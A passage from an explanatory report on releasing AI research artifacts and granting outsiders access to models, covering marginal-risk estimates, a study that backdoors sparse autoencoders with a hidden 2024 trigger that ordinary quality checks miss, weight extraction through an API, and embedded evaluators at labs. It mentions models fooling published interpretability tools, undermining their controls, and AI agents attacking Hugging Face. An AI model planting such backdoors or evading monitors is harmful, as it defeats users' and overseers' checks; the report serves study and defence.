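- consider how hard that additional risk would be to defend against;
- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to review research on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found too little evidence to tell how much risk open models added beyond that of existing technology. Some disagreements arose because researchers had examined different steps and made different assumptions.

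An example with invented numbers shows how the test works. Suppose 1,000 people want to use an open-weight model for fraud, and 200 of them can already get around its safeguards. A lab is considering releasing a tool that would let another 30 get around them, but would also help defenders stop 10% of all fraudsters. Each successful fraudster does $10,000 of damage.

Marginal risk = damage each × [number able with the tool × (1 − share stopped) − number able without it]

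= $10,000 × (230 × 0.9 − 200) = $70,000

If the tool helped defenders stop 15% instead, the result would be −$45,000, so the release would reduce harm. The two effects balance at about 13%.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose the model was closed and only five people could get around its safeguards. If the lab released the weights along with the tool, and the other numbers stayed the same, the marginal risk would be $10,000 × (207 − 5), or about $2 million.

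*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes developers for choosing inconsistent baselines. It also warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing because the baseline keeps moving. In the invented example, ten tools that each helped 30 more people get around the safeguards would all look fairly harmless compared with the previous one. Together they would raise the total from 200 people to 500.

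Shevlane and Dafoe had already objected to this kind of reasoning in 2020. They thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and disregard the arguments that another group will soon publish the same thing or that a paper adds only slightly to existing work.

This standard is too strict for artifacts that are already public, since a lab can't protect anyone by withholding something people can download elsewhere. It makes more sense for artifacts that rivals might release later. If every lab justifies its release by saying that others are about to do the same, they may all release something none would have released alone.

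The baseline for open-weight models can move quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. That put it ahead of GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities as of June 2026.

K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's own hacking test. By October, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81%, and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Judging by these scores, K3.1 Pro adds a lot of risk compared with K3 but none compared with V4.1-Flash.

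*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open releases with the best closed models, and giving those that surpass them the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. But it notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. A comparison at release also can't determine how much harm will follow, because users may fine-tune the model later.

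*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) similarly argued that developers should test how people could modify a model for misuse. It called for a more thorough assessment than a developer would otherwise need, because open-sourcing a model is irreversible.

### What a tool adds to public weights

Research on open models has shown that people can use a model's internal features to weaken its safety training. This is a reason for caution about releasing SAEs, but anyone with the skill to insert an SAE into a public model can usually also fine-tune the model or steer it by a simpler method. Few people are therefore likely to need a released SAE for this kind of misuse. Simple methods have also been found to steer models better than SAEs, which was disappointing for SAE research but is another reason to worry less about releasing them.

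A tool adds more risk if it removes the need for skill, for example by letting people switch off a model's refusals with one click. A lab that hosts such a tool on its own website can watch for abuse and withdraw the tool, but it loses that control if people can download it. Some other artifacts take no special skill to misuse, such as misaligned training data that someone could slip into another developer's training set.

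### Tampered sparse autoencoders

Attackers can also target the people who download a tool. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon et al., October 2026) showed that someone could alter an SAE so that it changed the behavior of any model that used it, without changing the model's own weights.

The attack works because researchers who steer a model with an SAE often replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Ahlers and colleagues changed only the decoder, which produces that reconstruction.

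In the earlier SAE example, the activation (4, 1) had feature strengths of 4 and 1, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose an attacker changes the first direction to (1, 0.5). The strengths are still 4 and 1, so the features look normal. But the reconstruction is now 4 × (1, 0.5) + 1 × (0, 1) = (4, 3), and the rest of the model uses that instead of (4, 1).

The team chose a harmless fault for the altered SAE, which was supposed to make a model add a line that prints "Hello World" to any program it wrote. To create training examples, the researchers gave a model 25 programming tasks, each with ten versions of an instruction to include that line, and saved the successful answers. They then inserted the SAE, removed the instruction, and trained the SAE's decoder until the model gave similar answers.

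The researchers tested the result on 139 other tasks, using public SAEs from Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Fudan University. With the original SAEs, the models never added the line. In a second experiment, they trained the SAEs to make the models add the line only if the prompt gave the year as 2024, not 2023. The last two columns of the table show how often a model behaved as intended for both years on the same task.

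| Model | SAEs from | Line added, median layer (range) | Both years correct, median layer | Both years correct, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope 2 | 92.4% (84.2–98.6%) | 9.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen-Scope | 87.8% (66.9–95.0%) | 10.1% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 88.1% (50.4–97.8%) | 14.0% | 68.3% |

The simple attack worked at every layer, but the hidden trigger was reliable only at some layers of Gemma. However, an attacker needs only one layer where the trigger is reliable, and can choose which SAE to distribute.

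Standard quality checks might miss the change. At the nine layers the team examined, reconstruction error rose by at most 4.2%, and scores for how well the features could control a model barely changed. At one Qwen layer, a measure of how well the model still predicted text fell from 77% to 60%. But someone without the original SAE might not have found 60% suspicious, because an untouched SAE for another Qwen layer scored only 22%.

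Testing the model's programming ability might not have helped either. Gemma and Qwen solved about as many problems with the altered SAEs as with the originals. Llama solved 67.6% without an SAE, 20.1% with the original at the median layer, and 33.8% with the altered one. A user who compared only the two SAEs might have preferred the altered one.

People who use an SAE only to see which features are active are not exposed to this attack, because the attack requires feeding the SAE's reconstruction back into the model. The experiments also tested just one harmless fault, with one training run for each layer. Ahlers and colleagues didn't try to find the strongest attack, so a determined attacker might do better.

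They suggest that publishers sign their files and that users compare a model's behavior with and without the SAE on a wide range of prompts, but they didn't test either defence. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, so it can't protect users from a dishonest publisher. Official releases from labs give people a trusted copy to compare with others. If labs released fewer tools, researchers would depend more on files from strangers.

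### Removing dangerous abilities before release

A developer can also try to make a release safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. According to the company's account, as summarized in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in a general dataset and security tasks in reinforcement learning, removed both, and kept ordinary programming tasks.

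The company compared the released model with a version trained without these removals. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the software run code of the model's choice. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released model on 81.0%.

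The released model therefore failed on 19.0% of tasks instead of 9.5%, but it was still much better at hacking than K3. Filtering prevented only about a sixth of what would have been a 57.2-percentage-point increase over K3's score of 33.3%. General programming skill may account for much of the remaining increase, in which case a developer couldn't remove that part of the increase without making the model worse at ordinary work.

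*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot did not claim to have made the model harmless. Its argument is about marginal risk, measured against the best closed models. According to Maier, Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

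The choice of baseline matters because the developer of a closed model can block suspicious requests and suspend accounts. Moonshot can't do either once people run K3.1 Pro on their own computers. An open model could therefore add risk even if it is somewhat weaker than a closed one.

Filtering also hurts defenders, because a model that is worse at finding flaws is less useful for checking their own software. Moonshot argued that open models help organizations inspect their software, including old programs that seldom get a security review. Because anyone can fine-tune the weights, someone could also try to restore the missing skill with new security data. A developer could estimate this risk by attempting the same fine-tuning before release and reporting how much training it took.

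An easier precaution for many research artifacts is to demonstrate the method on something harmless. Ahlers and colleagues could show that their attack worked without publishing an SAE that inserts dangerous code. Researchers who build model organisms can often do the same by choosing a mild fault, although results for mild faults may not apply to serious ones.

### Can understanding models speed up progress?

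In 2023, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered when to publish research on mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of how models compute their answers. They thought the decision should depend mainly on how much the work helps alignment (making models behave as people intend) compared with how much it helps developers build more capable models.

Hobbhahn and Chan began with the benefits of publishing, such as attracting more people to the field. The drawback is that people who understand how a system works usually find it easier to improve. Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged that interpretability had led to very few capability gains by 2023, and that most advances had come from general insights and trial and error. But they didn't find this very reassuring, because interpretability wasn't yet good enough to help alignment much either. They expected it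 to become more useful for alignment and capabilities together.

Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a small number of publications to have most of the impact, so a researcher who had published five minor results without causing harm couldn't assume that a major one would be safe. They therefore recommended publishing work widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and otherwise sharing it first with a few trusted people and organizations.

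Supporters of greater caution pointed out that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, and that improving a model is usually easier than understanding it. A published insight might therefore lead to a stronger model before a safer one. Some also expected trial and error to become less attractive as training grew more expensive, so developers would turn to interpretability research for ideas. They proposed a network of researchers from different organizations who would share results privately and promise not to use them to build stronger models.

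Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They argued that because interpretability is a small field, each publication helps it more than it helps capabilities research, which has many sources of ideas. They also argued that software tools improve as thousands of people use them, report faults and suggest changes, so secrecy does more damage than it would if the field needed only one brilliant insight.

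Hobbhahn's *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022) makes a more optimistic argument. It compares interpretability to a vaccine that protects people against a whole family of viruses without helping anyone make a more dangerous one. If a tool reveals that a model has a harmful aim, the model's developer can act immediately, but using the same tool to make a model stronger takes further work. Making a model safe also probably requires understanding it, while developers can make it stronger without that understanding, by trying changes and keeping whatever raises its score.

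Hobbhahn expected this advantage to be greatest for general methods and to disappear when researchers learn enough to improve a system but not enough to know why the improvement works. One reader also worried that a future misaligned model would probably train on the whole internet and could learn how a published tool works and how to fool it. Publication could then weaken a tool even if no developer used it to build a stronger model. Labs could partly guard against this by publishing the tool but keeping some of their tests private.

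### Evidence since 2023

Research on induction heads helped inspire new model designs such as Hyena, which aimed to process long texts with less computation. This is the best-known case of interpretability contributing to capabilities, and it was already public in 2023.

More recent examples support Hobbhahn and Chan's prediction that usefulness for both purposes would grow together. Alibaba used SAE features to correct unwanted habits during training, and Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders to help find faulty training data. Ahlers and colleagues cite research in which steering with SAE directions corrected some faulty programs but broke some working ones. These uses mostly repaired particular faults, and nothing suggests that they have brought much stronger models closer.

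Developers attribute their large gains to other causes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's improvement over K3 to much more post-training compute, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of types of tasks.

The evidence that publication helps interpretability research is also better now. The clearest example is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic improved with the help of outsiders' work. There is no comparable case of a published interpretability tool producing a large capability gain.

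This comparison probably understates the gains, because a lab that used interpretability to train a much better model would have a commercial reason not to disclose it. But a lab can use its own tools in training whether or not it releases them, so withholding a tool mainly slows the lab's rivals and outside researchers. Labs could make the risk easier to judge by reporting how they use interpretability in training and how much it helps, as Alibaba has partly done.

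## Supervised access in place of release

A lab that won't release an artifact can still let a few outsiders study it under the lab's rules. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. So it gives selected outsiders access and has them publish their conclusions. Everyone else has to take those conclusions partly on trust, so it matters what the outsiders could see and whether the lab could stop them from publishing.

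### How Anthropic Insights works

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude: the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

The groups worked through Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), a tool Anthropic's staff also use, and never saw the conversations themselves. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance a person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample. If the question has fixed answers, the tool counts them. If it is open-ended, software groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude describes each cluster. The tool drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, then gives the researcher the description and number of conversations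 for each remaining cluster.

The sorting method, k-means, gives each cluster a center. It assigns every answer to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its answers, and repeats. Suppose each answer were a single number, the answers were 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10, and there were two clusters. The method would put 1, 2 and 5 in one cluster and 9 and 10 in the other. The 5 isn't close to the other numbers, but the method has to put every answer in a cluster. Real clusters also have blurred edges, and a second run on the same data will produce different ones.

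### From proposal to publication

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the pilot, which began in February 2026. Anthropic picked three groups with expertise that its own team lacked, and it already had a relationship with each. This is a reasonable way to start a pilot, but it favors researchers the company knows. Anthropic has since posted a form for others who are interested.

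Each group proposed its own research questions. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped rewrite them so the tool could run them, and says it didn't steer anyone towards flattering results.

The groups then tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI. They could read those conversations and check whether Claude had answered the questions correctly, which they couldn't do with the real data. Anthropic's researchers normally refine a question over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

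WildChat was an imperfect substitute because its users do more casual and creative writing than Claude's do. As a result, some questions that had worked in the trial later produced misleading categories. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the tool.

After the trial, Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions. Anthropic then ran them at its own expense on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chatbot. METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, over a period that included the release of a new Claude model.

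The samples covered individuals on Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans but excluded Team, Enterprise and API users, so the studies leave out most organized business use. This probably matters most for METR's work on programmers' productivity, since many programmers use an account their employer provides. The Claude Code sample also included only people who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

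Anthropic's staff checked every cluster before sharing it. They kept most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users got around Claude's safeguards. They told the researchers which clusters they had changed or removed, and why.

| Group | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

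These figures cover open-ended questions and exclude the Oxford question that Anthropic removed entirely. The redacted clusters were larger than average, and Stanford's were more than twice the average size. These losses matter little for a study of how people work with Claude but would ruin a study of jailbreaks.

The groups had about 60 days to analyze the results and send Anthropic a draft. Their contracts let Anthropic review it on four grounds:

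- users' privacy;
- information that could help people break Anthropic's usage policies;
- Anthropic's confidential information;
- the accuracy of the research.

Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of how the tool works. Otherwise, the groups can publish whatever they conclude, even if it is unfavorable to Anthropic. But Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had the final say on which data the groups received, so the company could limit the evidence available to them.

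Anthropic also published the exact results each group received. Anyone can check the groups' counts or interpret the clusters differently, but only Anthropic can use the conversations to answer a new question.

### What the three groups found

The SALT Lab found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This was most common when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI minor tasks and keep the important ones. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Misunderstandings were common but often useful, because they made people clarify what they wanted.

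In Oxford's early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. METR's early results suggest that newer Claude models save programmers more time than older ones. METR compared how long tasks took with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. In an earlier study where the true times were known, Claude's estimates correlated with them. Oxford and METR were still writing up their work when Anthropic announced these findings.

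All of this depends on Claude's judgment. For Oxford's study, Claude assessed both its own behavior and the user's mood, so the link between them could partly reflect how Claude interprets conversations. When Anthropic's staff tested the tool in 2024, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster. But they tested only questions about a conversation's topic, and Anthropic warns researchers not to cite that figure for questions about emotions or Claude's conduct.

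Claude also tends to find problems when asked to look for them. It might label a correct answer "overconfidence" because it had no caveats. Anthropic recommends including a "nothing notable" option and advises against using the clusters to estimate how common a harm is. A researcher with the original text could read a few dozen examples and see whether the label was fair.

### The privacy audit

Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave it to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. They were asked to try to identify users, and had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. The test used the "motivated intruder" standard from Britain's data protection regulator. A motivated intruder is a competent person who will use any public source to identify someone. Anthropic assumed this person would also have the most capable AI models.

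The team couldn't identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source program because the cluster's description echoed distinctive wording from the program. That revealed nothing about any particular user, but Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. Larger clusters protect people better but make rare uses of Claude harder to study.

Hiding small clusters isn't always enough. Suppose the results for a cluster of 100 conversations show that 70% involved low frustration and 29% medium frustration. The tool hides the third category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that one conversation involved high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy violation only if it helps to expose a person, small group or organization.

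The audit covered what Anthropic published. It didn't test how securely the company stores the conversations, or what its own staff can do with them.

### Researchers inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Usage data can show how people use a model, but not what happens inside it. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive depending on their task, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

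Goodfire's role is the closest to the interpretability research that outsiders do on open models. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to study the internals of OpenAI's models, monitor training runs and look for faults. If the arrangement works, researchers from outside OpenAI will be able to test their methods on a leading closed model.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic. Those ties make Goodfire less suitable for telling the public whether OpenAI's models are safe, though they don't make it worse at finding bugs.

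The other three have a more critical role. METR intends to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar faults. Its access includes raw reasoning traces, transcripts from training and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

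These visits are longer than most earlier outside tests. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5.

METR has broader access at Anthropic. Over the past year it has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. In October 2026 six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Dmytro Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues.

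### Who can block publication

OpenAI's contracts with outside testers used to require its written approval before the testers published anything, according to excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The contracts also treated the results of tests on unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information, even when the testers had produced those results. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the contract wording didn't limit its review to those grounds.

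This arrangement was still in place in June 2026, when METR (2026) disclosed in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. A communications team's job is to protect a company's image, so readers had good reason to wonder how the post would have differed without that requirement.

METR had obtained better terms a few months earlier for a joint exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their best internal models and see the models' raw reasoning. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* explains that each company could decide which of its private evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* adds that, except where noted, METR left out nothing important to its conclusions.

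Anthropic went further in its October 2026 agreement, giving up any veto over METR's assessments. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR can also tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

OpenAI's new agreements are more restrictive. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI wouldn't confirm the information.

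Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These models can be more capable than the public ones, and a serious fault in one might be the most important thing Transluce finds. Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some of the people who oversee the company will still see these results.

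| Outside group | What the lab can remove or block |
|---|---|
| Stanford, Oxford and METR, using Anthropic Insights | Material covered by the four agreed grounds |
| METR at Anthropic | Details in narrow categories agreed beforehand |
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | Private evidence, but not conclusions |
| METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol | The whole post |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information and unconfirmed statements from staff |
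| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information and all results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Confidential information, under OpenAI's general terms |

A lab can also delay publication without blocking it. OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings come out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Unlike DeepMind's reported embargo on strategic papers, this delay has a clear safety purpose, because a published weakness is dangerous until someone fixes it.

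### Did OpenAI deliver what it promised?

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Several researchers told NPR that the November program fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could see the company's internal Slack messages.

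Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Von Arx thought this restriction was a serious loss because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Anthropic had noted the same lack of standards two months earlier in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), adding that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation either.

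The formal terms of access may matter less than whether employees feel free to cooperate. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly after the company fired the three of them. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during an investigation of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. The letter gives only their side of a dispute, but an evaluator who depends on staff for guidance would learn less if those staff feared for their jobs.

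### Remote access to a model's internals

Only a few people can work in a lab's offices, but remote access could reach hundreds. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, already provides remote access to large open-weight models, which it runs on shared computers.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *NNsight and NDIF*. A researcher uses a code library called NNsight to write an experiment, such as recording the activations at one layer or adding a steering direction to them. The library sends the instructions to NDIF, which carries them out while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked for. Many people can share one running copy of a model, which helps a great deal when the model is as expensive to run as Llama 3.1 405B.

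NDIF lowers the cost of studying models that anyone can download. A lab could use the same design for a closed model, and researchers have proposed similar arrangements. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, recommended research interfaces that give more access than customers get. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to work with a model's internals, and discussed technical, physical and legal ways to let them do so safely.

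The main technical difficulty is that unrestricted experiments could give the weights away. Suppose one step in a model multiplies its input, x, by a secret table of weights, W, and a visitor can choose x and see the result:

y = Wx

If x is (1, 0), y is the first column of W, and if x is (0, 1), y is the second. For an input with 8,192 numbers, 8,192 such experiments would copy all of W. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used a related method to recover most of the information in the final layer of two small OpenAI models, through the company's ordinary paid service and for less than $20.

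A lab could forbid visitors from choosing the input to individual layers, or cap how much data they take away. It could also return only summaries, such as the error rate of a visitor's probe. That would protect the weights well, but visitors, like the groups that used Anthropic Insights, couldn't look at individual cases to find out whether a result was wrong. None of the leading closed labs appears to offer outside researchers a general service of this kind for its commercial models.

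### What the EU expects

The most detailed official expectations come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should have qualified independent evaluators test each model, unless it is at least as safe as a similar model already assessed or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator.

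Under the code, developers should give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access once the model is on the market. Evaluators should be able to use the most capable version, see its reasoning traces and test a version with as few safeguards as possible. Developers shouldn't retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's 2025 contracts, by contrast, let the company refuse to approve publication.

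The access that the code requires after release doesn't include activations, checkpoints or training data, so a company could meet the requirement without letting anyone run a probe or an SAE on its model. The AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, when it investigates compliance or serious risks. That access is for regulators and the experts they appoint, not researchers in general.

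Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their new arrangements to that pledge.

### How supervised access compares with public release

Anyone who downloads Gemma Scope or Pythia can publish a harsh criticism of it without asking permission or worrying about losing access. Visitors to a lab are less free to criticize what they study there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff.

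Gyges raised this objection a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms. Anthropic's promise not to veto publication addresses part of it, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team, although Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot.

Supervised access is also slow. The Insights pilot took about six months from the first partnerships to the August announcement, and by then only one of the three groups had finished its write-up. Anthropic called the process slow by a lab's standards and expensive to run, and isn't sure how far it can expand. By contrast, at least six follow-up works appeared within four months of the Jacobian lens's public release, and Anthropic didn't have to review any of them.

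Reproducibility is a harder problem, because few of the current arrangements let anyone repeat a test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different task, so no team will check another's work. If Apollo reported that a model never tried to undermine its controls, a skeptical university group couldn't rerun the test.

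Other researchers object to how much control companies have over the data. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a project by researchers at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere who say companies release only the usage data they want people to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," said Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project. The Observatory combines seven existing datasets containing 24,521 conversations that people agreed to share, involving 52 models.

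That is about a tenth of the number in each Insights study. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and come from only 5,000 people, who may not be typical. But they cover ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude, so researchers can compare companies' models, which the Insights groups couldn't do. Shayne Longpre, the other co-leader, said that no single company's report gives the full picture.

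Reuel's criticism applies most strongly to reports that companies write themselves. In the Insights pilot, outsiders chose the questions and drew the conclusions, which made it harder for Anthropic to hide an unwelcome pattern. But Anthropic still chose the researchers, the dates and the types of customer, and it could remove clusters that nobody outside the company had seen.

Public artifacts often can't replace supervised access for research on a current closed model. The Observatory, for example, can't show how people used Claude Code in spring 2026. Labs could make supervised studies easier to check by letting a second group repeat them. This would be fairly simple for Insights. A group with no ties to Anthropic could ask the company to run the same questions on a new sample, then compare the answers with those that Stanford, Oxford and METR received.
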